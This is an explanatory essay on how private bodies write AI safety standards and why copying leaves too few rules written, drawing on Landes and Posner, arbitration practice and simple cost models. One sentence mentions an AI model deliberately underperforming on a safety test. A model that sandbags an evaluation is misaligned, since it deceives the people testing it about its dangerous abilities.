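# Private standard-setting for AI safety and the free-riding problem of precedents

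## What private safety standards are and who can use them without paying

In private standard-setting, companies, associations, insurers and non-profit bodies write safety and quality requirements instead of governments. Electrical goods and the internet both depend on such standards, and artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly does too. Many of the tests that an AI model goes through before release, and many of the procedures that its maker promises to follow, come from private documents. Writing these documents takes expert time, but once one is public, anyone can use it without sharing the cost, so its author may never recover the money. William Landes and Richard Posner raised the same problem in 1979 about private judges, whose reasoned rulings guide people who never paid for them.

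### The basic terms

An electric pressure cooker holds steam under a lid, and a buyer in a shop cannot tell whether the lid will hold. A standard is a written set of requirements against which someone can judge the product. The one that covers this appliance comes from UL, a private American safety organisation: UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* requires a pressure cooker to withstand five times its maximum design pressure. The work does not end with the first edition. The latest text, ANSI's *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* (2026), dates from June 9, 2026 and changes the requirements for electric pressure cookers, among others. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.)

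In testing, a laboratory puts a sample cooker under pressure and records what happens. An audit examines records and procedures to see, for example, whether the factory checks every batch of lids and can prove it. Certification is a statement by an outside body, usually based on such evidence, that the product meets the standard. The certifier may then let the manufacturer display a certification mark, a legally protected label. A manufacturer can also declare that its own product meets the standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that companies generally use such declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well.

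In accreditation, another body in turn checks the competence and independence of the certifier or auditor. The federal safety agency OSHA does something very similar for electrical products in American workplaces. It recognises private laboratories, which certify products under their own registered marks, and audits the laboratories afterwards. Separate organisations can write a standard and certify against it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes standards but leaves certification to independent, largely private firms, which issue certificates in their own names.

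A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord gives no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, an AI company can hold a valid certificate for its management procedures even if nobody outside the company has tested its latest model.

Suppose a shop chain returns ten thousand cookers because the lids have warped, and the manufacturer refuses a refund. Their contract may require arbitration, in which the two sides agree on a private judge whose decision binds them. The arbitration rules of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, keep the decision confidential. But if an arbitrator publishes the reasons, and they explain how much warping makes a lid unsafe, other manufacturers and shops can use them to settle their own disputes. The ruling then becomes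 a precedent, a past decision whose reasons guide later cases. Here, the word also covers a published AI safety rule that other companies copy, which works in much the same way although no judge took part.

### Two kinds of free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and if it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that the definition depends on features of the good, not on who supplies it, so a private company can produce one. Standards nearly meet this definition. Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, wrote that they have "considerable public good content", but a publisher can charge for the text and a certifier can withhold its mark. Weiss and Toyokuku (1996), in *Free-ridership in the standards-setting process*, examined who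 bears the development cost of a standard in the case of 10BaseT, which is used in Ethernet computer networks.

People can free-ride on a standard in two ways. They can use the rule without helping to pay for writing it, or they can benefit from the trust or safety that other people's compliance creates without complying themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a similar distinction between cases that require contributing resources and cases that require restraint, such as limiting pollution.

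An invented example shows why the difference matters. A developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) called Alder spends a year working with biologists on a test of whether a chatbot would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Alder publishes the test with a rule that a model must pass it before release. A rival, Birch, copies the document word for word, runs the test, and holds back a model that fails. Another rival, Cedar, praises the industry's commitment to safety but releases its model on schedule without testing it. Customers and regulators who trust AI companies because of Alder and Birch extend some of that trust to Cedar.

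Birch copied Alder's rule without paying, but it has borne the full burden of complying with it, and Alder may well be glad that it did. The rule sometimes delays Alder's products, which hurts Alder less if Birch accepts the same delays. A disaster at Birch would also damage confidence in Alder, so Alder benefits if the rule helps prevent one. Alder may also benefit legally, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can consider what is widely accepted in its field, and each adoption brings Alder's rule closer to being widely accepted. A developer that sells itself on being safer than its rivals is an exception, because copying erodes that advantage.

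Reimbursing Alder would not solve the problem with Cedar, which could pay its full share of the biologists' fees and still skip the test. Cedar's conduct would change if someone checked whether it ran the test and skipping it had a consequence, such as being denied a certification mark or insurance, or breaking the law. But inspecting Cedar would not reimburse Alder. The two remedies can also conflict. If Alder charged for its document to recover its costs, Birch might decide to do without it, and one fewer company would run the test.

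### Who writes AI safety standards, and why governments use them

As of late 2026, several kinds of organizations write private standards for AI safety. Developers publish safety policies for their own models. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) reports that most of them cover management, governance and terminology. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. MLCommons, a consortium of engineers and companies, produces safety benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading developers, works on best practices. Certification companies now produce documents such as AIUC-1, and insurers can set conditions for cover. Government institutes such as NIST publish guidance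 that companies use in much the same way, though it falls outside private standard-setting.

Governments rely on private standard-setters mainly for technical knowledge and speed. Mueller and Yoo report that private salaries for people with new doctorates in AI can reach $800,000, which few agencies could match. They also note that the EU's drafters spent more than a year on a law that assumed each AI system would serve a single purpose, then had to overhaul it when ChatGPT reached a hundred million users within two months. A legislature can cite a standard instead of writing the technical detail itself. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, explains that a company that meets the European standards under the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must prove its compliance some other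 way.

### The case for private standards and the objections

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards, though imperfect like every real institution, have fewer shortcomings than government regulation. One reason is that standards compete. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main wireless link between devices and local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed, and no regulator had to guess the outcome. Standards bodies compete as well. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers lost patience with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force and founded a separate body for the web. Mueller and Yoo add that the people who build AI systems see new risks before officials do. They also note that private standards, unlike statutes, can apply across national borders, so a company can build one system to a widely accepted set of requirements instead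 of a different one for each country.

Most of these successes are standards that let machines connect, which makes the history less encouraging for safety. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish such standards from those that limit harm to other people. Companies adopt connection standards with little prompting because a laptop that cannot join a network is hard to sell, whereas a chatbot works just as well for its buyer if the developer skipped the pathogen test. Mueller and Yoo partly concede the point, acknowledging that some AI standards, such as those against discrimination, impose costs on a company without an immediate, tangible benefit.

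They offer several reasons why companies might comply anyway. The threat of regulation can push an industry to behave better, and they cite empirical work by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett on corporate environmentalism. Existing law on negligence, defective products and discrimination already applies to AI, and following a recognised standard can help a defendant show reasonable care, though this is not conclusive. They also expect a public backlash against companies that leave a strict standards body for a lenient one.

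Two of these pressures come from the state, so the argument for private rules presupposes a government that is able and willing to act. Mueller and Yoo accept this, and want government to enforce commitments and back the system. The backlash is less dependable because it requires customers to tell a strict standard from a lax one, and many of the 50 AI standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the number of competing documents. The experts also reported low adoption, with the exception of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which some companies had begun to use. No public dataset records who follows which standard.

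Another objection is capture, in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them towards their own interests. Participation takes time, which costs money. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid delegates who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Formal consensus is a weak protection because it does not require unanimity. In Mueller and Yoo's example, civil-society members make up 15 per cent of a standards body and mostly object to a proposal, but the body can still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agrees and has made a genuine effort to meet the objections. They propose requiring consensus within each group separately. They also observe, fairly, that lobbyists bend public regulation too, so capture is a poor reason to prefer governments in general. It remains unclear who would pay for under-represented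 groups to attend.

Speed is a mixed advantage. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. Efforts to include more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. But Mueller and Yoo warn that a standard written before anyone knows what works may give only an illusion of safety. Their example is ISO's design for computer networks in the 1980s, which many governments backed but which lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tried out. With safety rules, however, waiting for proven methods leaves the public exposed.

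Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems on which experts broadly agree, rather than on the frontier. A standard for a shipping container can give all the dimensions and performance requirements a manufacturer needs. A standard for advanced AI might require a developer to evaluate its model for dangerous abilities, but somebody still has to write the evaluation and revise it as models change. Roberts and Ziosi would give that work to quicker organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, in partnership with the traditional bodies.

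Their evidence covers only bias in language models, and they do not present it as representative. Bias is unusually hard to standardise across borders. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a standard based on an American rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as a sign of discrimination. A test of whether a model gives help with pathogens should provoke less disagreement of this kind. The problems of timing and of who takes part still apply, however. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from the traditional standards bodies and as preferring quicker venues.

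Much of the detailed rule-writing for the newest models therefore falls to developers and young organisations. They can move fast, but they have no settled source of income for this work and little power over anyone who ignores the rules they write.

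## Why private judges and rule-writers may produce too few rules

The economist William Landes and the law professor Richard Posner concluded in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1978) that a free market could settle disputes reasonably well but would probably produce too few rules. Wagner, in *The Dispute Resolution Market*, says that people have increasingly treated adjudication as a service that competitors sell since the paper came out as a journal article in 1979. The argument about rules also applies to people who write safety tests for AI models.

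### What a private judge can sell

A court decides whether somebody has broken a rule and, if it publishes its reasons, also creates a precedent. These two jobs can be done separately. A jury settles a case without creating a precedent, while a legislature only writes rules.

Landes and Posner saw few obstacles to a market in settling disputes. In the dispute over warped cooker lids, the shop chain and the manufacturer must both accept the arbitrator, so an arbitrator known for siding with manufacturers would soon run out of work. Competition therefore rewards competent and impartial judges. The state may still have to make the loser pay. It may also have to deal with a party who expects to lose and so rejects every judge the other side proposes. A contract can largely prevent this by fixing in advance how a judge will be chosen, but strangers, such as two drivers in a collision, have no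 such contract.

Rules are much harder to sell than decisions. Suppose the arbitrator in the cooker case spends an extra week writing out the reasons. The shop chain and the manufacturer paid for a decision, which they would have had anyway. Most of the benefit of the explanation goes to outsiders, including rival arbitrators, who can apply the same reasoning without working it out themselves. The explanation may even reduce the arbitrator's future income, because people who know how a case will end have less reason to bring it.

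One remedy would be a royalty paid whenever someone cites the ruling. Landes and Posner doubted that this would work, because lawyers can use a ruling without citing it, especially in the private negotiations that end most disputes. AI developers could similarly build their own version of a published test without crediting the source.

Private judges might still write opinions to advertise. Well-argued opinions would show future clients that a judge is competent and fair, and they would also serve as precedents. Landes and Posner considered this only plausible, because a judge with a cheaper way to advertise would use it, and they knew of no arbitration provider that advertised with written opinions. They also allowed that some judges enjoy shaping the law and would do it without extra pay. The same is surely true of some people who write AI standards. But the desire for influence may not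 produce enough rules, and it leads people to write the rules they would like to see rather than the ones users most need.

The way judges are paid also affects the rules they write. Until 1825, English judges earned part of their income from litigants' fees. A judge who controls the precedents and earns a fee per case has a reason to write confusing opinions, since confusion brings more cases. Landes and Posner suggested that this might explain why England ended the fees around the time it began to report judges' opinions more systematically. In their view, payment by the case suits only judges who do not make rules.

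Bruce Benson, an economist who defends private law, answers this point with a proposal quoted in Caplan (1993), *The Economics of Non-State Legal Systems*, a thesis that also defends private law. Benson suggests that organisations contract with a judge in advance for a flat fee. Each hearing then adds to the judge's costs but not to the fee, so the judge earns more by writing clear rules that prevent disputes. Benson compares the arrangement to an American health plan that charges its members a fixed amount and saves money when they stay well.

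A judge paid a flat fee in advance no longer profits from confusion, which answers one part of Landes and Posner's argument. But the flat fee doesn't stop copying. Caplan concedes that arbitration firms might wait for their competitors to develop rules and then take the best ones, and suggests this may be why Visa keeps secret the code it applies to disputes between its member banks. Secrecy protects the rule-writer's investment but makes the rule useless as a precedent. Outsiders also cannot judge whether a secret safety rule is any good.

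### The captured share

A small model shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose that n organisations could use a rule, that the rule is worth v₁ to one of them, v₂ to another and so on up to vₙ, and that it costs c to write. Writing it makes the group as a whole better off if

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c.

The author compares the cost with its own income instead. If a is the captured share, meaning the fraction of the rule's total value that the author can turn into income, the author will write the rule only if

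a(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) > c.

Whenever a is below one, some rules are worth writing but would lose their author money.

If ten AI developers would each gain $0.5 million from a shared testing standard that costs $2.4 million to write, their combined gain of $5 million would exceed the cost by $2.6 million. But no developer would write it alone, because it would spend $2.4 million to gain $0.5 million. An outside author who could benefit only by selling the standard would have to collect at least 48 per cent of its total value (2.4 ÷ 5) to break even. A developer that wrote the standard would need slightly less, because it would already gain $0.5 million from using it. It would have to collect the remaining $1.9 million from the other nine developers, or about 42 per cent of their $4.5 million gain.

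The result changes if the developers differ in size. If one developer valued the standard at $2.6 million and the other nine shared the remaining $2.4 million of value, the large developer would pay for the whole standard and let the others copy it. An industry with a dominant company may therefore get rules that an industry of equal-sized companies would not, although the dominant company will write them to suit itself. More users help only an outside author. With a hundred developers valuing the standard at $0.5 million each, an outsider could break even by collecting 4.8 per cent of the total value, but each developer would still be unwilling to write the standard alone.

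Lost business raises the share of a standard's value that its author must capture to cover the cost. If publishing the standard cost its author $0.6 million in hearings or consulting work that was no longer needed, that share would rise from 48 to 60 per cent. Benson's prepaid judge, however, gains from having fewer hearings. If clear rules saved the judge $0.6 million in hearings, the required share would fall to 36 per cent. But a judge can charge only clients. Without that saving, a prepaid author with three of the ten developers under contract could earn at most $1.5 million from the standard, even by charging them its full value to them, and would need at least five under contract to cover the cost.

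### Conflicting, vague and one-sided rules

Even if private judges published many rules, the rules might be poor. Landes and Posner expected competing judges to produce conflicting precedents, so a person could not learn the legal consequences of a planned activity without knowing which judge would hear a future dispute. They compared precedents to electrical sockets and railway gauges, which are far more useful when everybody has the same kind. Many industries have agreed on common dimensions without a monopoly, but Landes and Posner could not see how the precedents of rival judges would converge on the best rule.

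Their example is the sonic boom, the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound, which can break windows on the ground. Suppose the best rule for society makes the aircraft's owner pay for all such damage. A private judge's customers are the two parties to a dispute, and both must consent to a hearing. A judge who adopted this rule would never hear a sonic-boom case, because no aircraft owner would agree to appear, even though the rule would greatly benefit society.

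Private judges need both parties' consent, which also discourages precise rules. If a rule makes clear who will win, the other party will refuse to submit to that judge. Judges who want business will therefore prefer loose standards that give both sides some hope. A private body that certifies AI models could face a similar temptation. A requirement to take "appropriate measures" against misuse attracts almost every developer as a client, but a numerical limit on how often a model may help with a pathogen drives away developers whose models would exceed it.

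Private judging can also leave old rules too precise. Landes and Posner describe the Yurok people of California, who had no government but had a developed system of private judging. Each side in a dispute hired two to four unrelated go-betweens from another community, who gathered the evidence and decided on damages. They applied very precise inherited rules, with no general principles to soften them. Landes and Posner conjectured that go-betweens hired for a single dispute had no reason to develop such principles, because the benefit would have gone to people in later disputes who were not paying them.

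Defenders of private law reply that parties can choose their judge before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. Landes and Posner accept that this removes the bias towards vagueness. A shop and a manufacturer signing a contract both gain from a clear rule about warped lids, whoever turns out to need it. *Judicial Organisation and Administration* (Kornhauser 1998), a survey of the economic literature on courts, reports a similar conclusion by the economist Steven Shavell. In Shavell's analysis, agreements made before a dispute are socially desirable because they can lower costs, encourage people to keep their promises and reduce the number of court cases. He found no such advantage in agreements made afterwards.

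Caplan adds that customers would leave an arbitrator whose rules were muddled, and that they do not all need the same rules, just as they do not all need the same kind of restaurant. Benson, like Mueller and Yoo, also sees the ability to cross national borders as an advantage of private rules.

All of these replies concern people who have a contract with each other. The householder with the broken windows had no contract with the aircraft's owner, and the victim of a poison made with a chatbot's help would have none with the developer. In the captured-share model, suppose the ten developers' standard is worth $5 million to them and another $20 million to members of the public, who pay nobody for it. A more thorough version costing $6 million would then be worth writing, since the total benefit is $25 million. But even if better contracts among developers let the author charge them the full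 $5 million, the author would still lose $1 million.

Landes and Posner made an exception for close-knit associations. A securities exchange or a religious community can expel a member who refuses to accept a judge or obey a ruling, and expulsion hurts if membership is valuable. Such a group can also, in effect, tax its members to pay for rules. Landes and Posner's example is the body of Jewish religious law that rabbis built up by interpreting the Old Testament in disputes brought before them. There are few leading AI developers, so they might form such a group and split the cost of a standard. But Landes and Posner warned that a faction might seize control of an association and use it to take wealth from the other members.

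A similar worry arises in the debate over whether private firms could supply an entire legal system. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman imagined competing protection firms that would agree on arbitrators for disputes between their customers. Tyler Cowen objected in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that firms able to cooperate on courts could also collude, shut out newcomers and come to resemble a government. Friedman answered that each pair of firms would bargain over the rules between their own customers, which would make law largely a private good. His answer is strongest where everyone affected is a customer of one of the two firms. Cowen's objection seems more relevant to AI safety, because any group of developers that cooperates closely enough to enforce a common safety rule could also write one that new competitors would struggle to meet.

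Governments would not necessarily write better rules. Landes and Posner said that settling the question would require a careful comparison of costs, and Caplan complains that critics of the market tend to compare it with an ideal government. He argues that real public judges can pursue their own politics and get little feedback when a rule turns out badly. Kornhauser objects that Landes and Posner never explain why legislatures could not supply the missing rules. They did consider leaving rules to legislatures and disputes to private judges, but thought it might be cheaper for the same people to do both. That could well be true of AI testing, where the people who run a test are usually the first to learn how it fails.

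### Innovation without ownership

Caplan's main reply is that Landes and Posner's argument would also rule out many innovations that exist. If people created only what they could own, nobody would have invented the supermarket, whose originator could not charge the chains that copied it. Car makers restyle their models and companies reorganise even though competitors are free to imitate them. As evidence that inventors have other ways to profit, he cites a survey in which 650 executives in charge of research and development rated several methods of earning a return on an innovation from 1 ("not effective at all") to 7 ("very effective").

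| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Being first | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Better sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 |

For both products and processes, patents scored lower than being first, the experience gained from an early start (the "learning curve"), and good sales and service. Caplan also cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who pointed out that competitors need time to notice an invention and decide that it is worth copying. Even then, imitation can be expensive. Building an airliner similar to a rival's, even after inspecting it, requires detailed drawings of every part, prototypes and extensive tests.

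The survey weakens the claim that nobody will create what they cannot own. But Landes and Posner's economic argument depends only on the milder claim that people will create too little, which the survey cannot test. Supermarkets were created, but nobody can count the equally useful ideas that inventors dropped because copying would have taken most of the profit.

The executives were also rating products that companies sell. A new product earns money during the months before imitators catch up, but competitors can read the full text of a rule the day it is published. Keeping the rule secret would restore that delay, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule that others are meant to follow.

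Scherer's airliner example suggests that the comparison does hold for the skill needed to use a test. A developer can download a pathogen test in a minute but may lack the biologists to grade the answers or the experience to recognise a model that is deliberately underperforming. The test's author has both and can sell that skill even though it cannot sell the text, which fits the high rating executives gave to service. If running tests and giving advice bring in enough money, the author can write the rule at a loss to advertise those services.

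Caplan thinks copyright also offers some protection. Large arbitration firms that published their rulebooks could sue a major competitor for plagiarism and ignore small users. But copyright protects wording much better than ideas, so a rival that reworded the rules would face little legal risk.

### Rules that grow from custom

Many rules have no author. Caplan follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described language, morals and much of law as systems that grew without anyone designing them. In an essay on Hayek and Posner, Todd Zywicki and Anthony Sanders contrast this with Posner's view that judges and legislators consciously make law. If Hayek is right, asking who will pay the author of a rule may be the wrong question. No one would have profited from inventing a whole language, but a useful new word helps the first person who says it, and others then pick it up. Caplan thinks customary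 law grows in the same way, through small changes that each benefit the person who makes them.

His modern example comes from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, and found that they live by rules that often differ from the official law. The owner of a straying cow pays for all the damage it does, and a rancher who builds a worthwhile fence can bill the neighbours for part of the cost. Almost nobody sues; an injured party first gives notice, then spreads truthful gossip, and only after that seizes or destroys some of the offender's property. Ellickson thinks the system lasts because following simple customs takes less effort than learning the law.

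Even when rules develop gradually through custom, each developer still captures only a share of the benefit. If the ten developers' standard were divided into a hundred equal improvements, each would cost $24,000 and be worth $5,000 to every developer. Each improvement would be worth making for the group, which would gain $50,000, but not for any single developer. Small steps help only when some are worth more to their inventor than they cost, or when they come free as a by-product of other work. A rancher who mends a fence gets an intact fence whatever the neighbours do, but a developer that spends a month improving a pathogen test may get little beyond a delayed product.

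The most famous case of private customary law is the law merchant, which defenders describe as a system of rules that medieval European traders made, judged and enforced themselves. Benson (2010) argues in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market* that similar systems evolve wherever commerce emerges, including in colonial America and more recently in Eastern Europe and East Asia. According to Caplan, merchant courts worked out rules on credit, contracts and damages while national governments ignored the need for them.

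Benson also argues, in a passage that Caplan quotes, that public courts adopted merchants' rules because they would otherwise have lost the merchants' business. He was replying to Landes and Posner, who observed that arbitrators usually apply the same rules as public courts and inferred that the arbitrators borrow them. Landes and Posner do accept that English courts absorbed doctrines from the merchant courts. Caplan is sympathetic to Benson but doubts that all of his claim holds today, because public courts can now overrule private ones. He also cites Ellickson's observation that America's Uniform Commercial Code often gives legal force to merchants' customs.

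Several historians doubt that the medieval system existed in this form. Stephen Sachs, in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), studied the records of an English fair and found that merchants there were under considerable local control and that commercial rules varied from one town or fair to another. Emily Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argued that the most widespread commercial practices arose from contracts and statutes, while merchants' customs were usually local. On their account, the law merchant is poor evidence that a single body of private law can arise and spread across a continent without public authority.

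Even if Benson's history were right in every detail, it would show only that private groups can create rules and that public courts then copy them without paying. Landes and Posner expect too few rules because of this copying. The merchants could tolerate it because they needed the rules for their own trade and recovered the cost there. They were also making rules for deals between merchants. Ellickson himself warns that the norms of a close-knit community may neglect outsiders, who are the people AI safety rules most need to protect.

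### How quickly rules lose their value

A rule can bring benefits for years, so its value depends on how quickly it goes out of date. In *Legal Precedent*, Landes and Posner (1976) treated past rulings as a stock of capital, like a company's machines. Rulings lose value because their information becomes less useful as the world changes, not because they wear out physically. For example, a decision about colliding horse-drawn wagons loses some of its value once people drive cars.

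Suppose a rule brings a benefit of B at the end of its first year, and the benefit then shrinks by a fraction d every year. With an interest rate of r, the rule is worth

B/(1 + r) + B(1 − d)/(1 + r)² + B(1 − d)²/(1 + r)³ + … = B/(r + d).

Depreciation reduces a precedent's value exactly as a higher interest rate would. Landes and Posner's formula expresses this as a yearly rent. If the cost of writing rules is constant, courts should keep adding precedents until the yearly benefit of the last one equals its cost multiplied by r + d, where r is the interest rate and d is the depreciation rate.

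To measure d, they took 658 decisions that American federal appeals courts issued in 1974 and 1975 and noted the age of the earlier cases the judges cited. They then divided the number of citations to each past year's cases by the number of opinions courts wrote that year. The faster this ratio fell with age, the faster precedents were losing their value. Most estimates were between 2 and 7 per cent a year. For appeals-court precedents across all subjects, the figure was 4 or 5 per cent, depending on the statistical method.

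By contrast, appeals-court precedents in civil rights, a field with much new legislation, lost about 33 per cent of their value each year. By 1974 only 28 per cent of those written since 1952 survived on this measure, compared with 67 per cent of all appeals-court precedents written since 1949. The civil-rights estimate is based on only 43 decisions, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Landes and Posner also expected narrow rules to lose value faster than broad ones. For example, a general principle about liability for accidents should outlast a ruling that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings. They tested this by comparing precedents from the Supreme Court, which they assumed makes broader rulings, with those from other courts. The Supreme Court's precedents lost value more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons.

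More recent work suggests that even Supreme Court rulings age fairly quickly. In *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Black and Spriggs (2013) found that citations to a case fell between its first and twentieth years by about 81 per cent in the Supreme Court and 85 per cent in the appeals courts, or roughly 8 to 10 per cent a year at a constant rate. The 1976 figures come from a different measure, so the gap does not show that ageing has sped up. Black and Spriggs also found that few of the characteristics they examined had much effect on the pace, so predictions about how long a particular rule will last should be cautious.

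AI rules have no citation record comparable to that of precedents, so any estimate of their depreciation rate is a guess. The guess should differ between parts of a rule. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release could stay useful for decades. The test questions may become obsolete much sooner, because they no longer distinguish between models once most can answer them or the answers leak into training data. A test that loses half its value in two years depreciates by about 29 per cent a year, several times the average for precedents in the 1976 study.

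The effect on an author's prospects is severe. Suppose the ten developers' $2.4 million standard brings them a combined benefit of $1 million in its first year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

| Yearly depreciation | Value of the standard | Share the author must capture |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $11.1 million | 22% |
| 15% | $5.0 million | 48% |
| 33% | $2.6 million | 91% |
| 50% | $1.8 million | More than 100% |

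The 48 per cent in the original example corresponds to a standard that loses 15 per cent of its value each year. At the rate for ordinary precedents, an author could give away more than three-quarters of the value and still break even. At the civil-rights rate, almost any copying would make the project a loss. If the standard loses 50 per cent of its value each year, it costs more than it is worth to the developers as a group, though it may still be worth the cost to the public.

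The argument from custom is especially weak when rules become outdated quickly. Landes and Posner thought that a system of customary law would probably break down under rapid social change, because custom evolves slowly and nobody has the power to repeal an outdated rule. Caplan cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein for the opposite view, that complex modern societies need a small number of simple, constant rules. Epstein may be right about general duties, such as honesty about test results, but a constant rule cannot specify each year's test questions about pathogens. Custom also develops through repeated small failures, which is too dangerous a way for a society to learn about engineered diseases.

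Courts have a quicker way to replace precedents that have lost their value, which also works without paying anyone for new ones. In the 1976 study, Landes and Posner argued that when old precedents lose their value, people become less sure of the law and take more disputes to court, which produces new precedents as a by-product. Consistent with this, they found that a 10 per cent rise in the depreciation rate went with a rise of about 7 per cent in the rate at which courts produced new precedents. Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, makes a related argument about contract law. When many pairs of people face similar disputes, the ruling in the first case to reach court may clarify the law enough that the rest never go. The parties' choices about what to litigate therefore make the law clearer, even if judges gain nothing by it.

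This mechanism needs public courts, or at least judges who publish their reasons. Landes and Posner themselves thought a public subsidy for litigation might be justified, because people could otherwise turn to cheaper private arbitration that creates no precedents. The mechanism also needs a dispute, which in AI safety will often mean that the harm has already happened. Litigation is therefore a poor source of tests for dangers that nobody has yet experienced, though it could supply rules about misleading safety claims or faulty products reasonably well.

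Being first may be a greater advantage when rules change quickly. A rival that copies last year's test gets a document that is losing value, while the original author may already be working on the next one. The author can charge for early access to revisions and for help in using them. This works only if users want the current version, and a developer that only wants to look responsible may prefer an old test that its model passes easily.

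Benson's prepaid contract also suits a rule that needs constant revision better than a one-off sale does, because the contract brings in money every year. Keeping the $2.4 million standard up to date would cost about $216,000 a year, including interest, if it depreciated at 4 per cent, and about $912,000 at 33 per cent. But a client can cancel the contract and copy whatever the rule-writer has made public, so the rule-writer needs to sell something that clients lose when they stop paying.

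## Selling dispute resolution and publishing the rulings

A private judge can refuse to hear clients who don't pay, so fees for settling disputes might also fund the making of rules. For example, a software vendor and its customer could name a private forum in their contract. If they had a dispute, both would pay the forum, an arbitrator would decide the case, and the forum would publish the reasons. Other companies would adjust their products and contracts to the ruling. Some would name the forum in their own contracts because they could predict its decisions, and their fees would pay for later rulings.

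This arrangement is most likely to fail at publication. If Landes and Posner are right that written reasons add to the cost without benefiting the parties who pay, general arbitration services will not publish them, but associations will, because they can charge their members.

### Who gives reasons

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers arbitration to anyone whose contract calls for it. In 1978 Landes and Posner reported that its arbitrators wrote no opinions. Citing earlier writers, they added that trade associations often had appeal tribunals and treated past decisions as precedents, while general arbitration did neither. This evidence fitted their theory but was a weak test of it, because it came from one large provider and some second-hand remarks.

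The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein made a fuller comparison in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (2007). Of 12 trade associations that ran their own tribunals, nine gave opinions that stated the facts, referred to the rule and drew some conclusions. In the other three, practice varied or was unclear. AAA arbitrators normally gave a bare award, which states only who must pay how much. So did those of the American Seed Trade Association, which had adopted the AAA's rules. The 12 associations were not a random sample, and Bernstein often had to infer from the wording of the rules whether a tribunal gave opinions, so the exact count matters less than the overall pattern.

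The AAA's own explanation, given in its guide for arbitrators, was that a careless phrase in a written opinion could help the losing party delay enforcement in court. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the economic argument. Association arbitrators face the same legal risk, but some associations can expel a member who refuses to accept an award.

Arbitrators in general arbitration have since begun giving reasons more often, but awards are still rarely published. The American Arbitration Association's *The 2022 AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Significant Amendments* (2022) notes that parties are requesting reasoned awards in more cases, and describes a new rule requiring the AAA and its arbitrators to keep awards confidential. The 1978 argument therefore gave too little weight to some parties' willingness to pay to learn why they won or lost, but other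 companies get no guidance from reasons that are kept confidential.

The AAA's international division, the ICDR, is more open. Crowell & Moring's *AAA-ICDR Seeks to Increase Efficiency, Transparency and Diversity in Arbitration* describes a partnership with Jus Mundi, a legal research company, and a rule that gives parties six months to object before the division publishes a redacted award. According to Jus Mundi's *What is the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR)?*, the public can read these awards for free. The company conceals the parties' identities where necessary but leaves in the names of the arbitrators and law firms. Arbitrators can therefore advertise themselves by writing well-argued awards, the motive that Landes and Posner considered only plausible. But a company embarrassed by a ruling can object to its publication, which limits the value of the published awards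 as a source of rules.

### Grain, cotton and diamonds

Trade associations vary a good deal. The table describes the grain tribunal under its 2025 rules, the cotton tribunals around 2001 and the diamond tribunal in the early 1990s.

| Tribunal | Written reasons | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| National Grain and Feed Association | Required | Anyone |
| Cotton merchants and mills | Usually | Members of both associations |
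| Memphis Cotton Exchange | Usually | The two parties |
| Diamond Dealers Club, New York | None | Nobody |

The grain association comes closest to funding published rulings with fees. Its main class of members must arbitrate trade disputes with each other. Under its latest rules, each party pays 2.5 per cent of the claim, with a minimum of $2,500 and a maximum of $40,000 (NGFA, 2025). Three arbitrators from the industry decide the case, and the association publishes every decision on its website with the parties' names. The association counted 137 new cases in 2022 (NGFA, 2023). At today's minimum fee, that many cases would bring in at least $685,000 if both sides always paid and nobody settled early enough to earn a refund.

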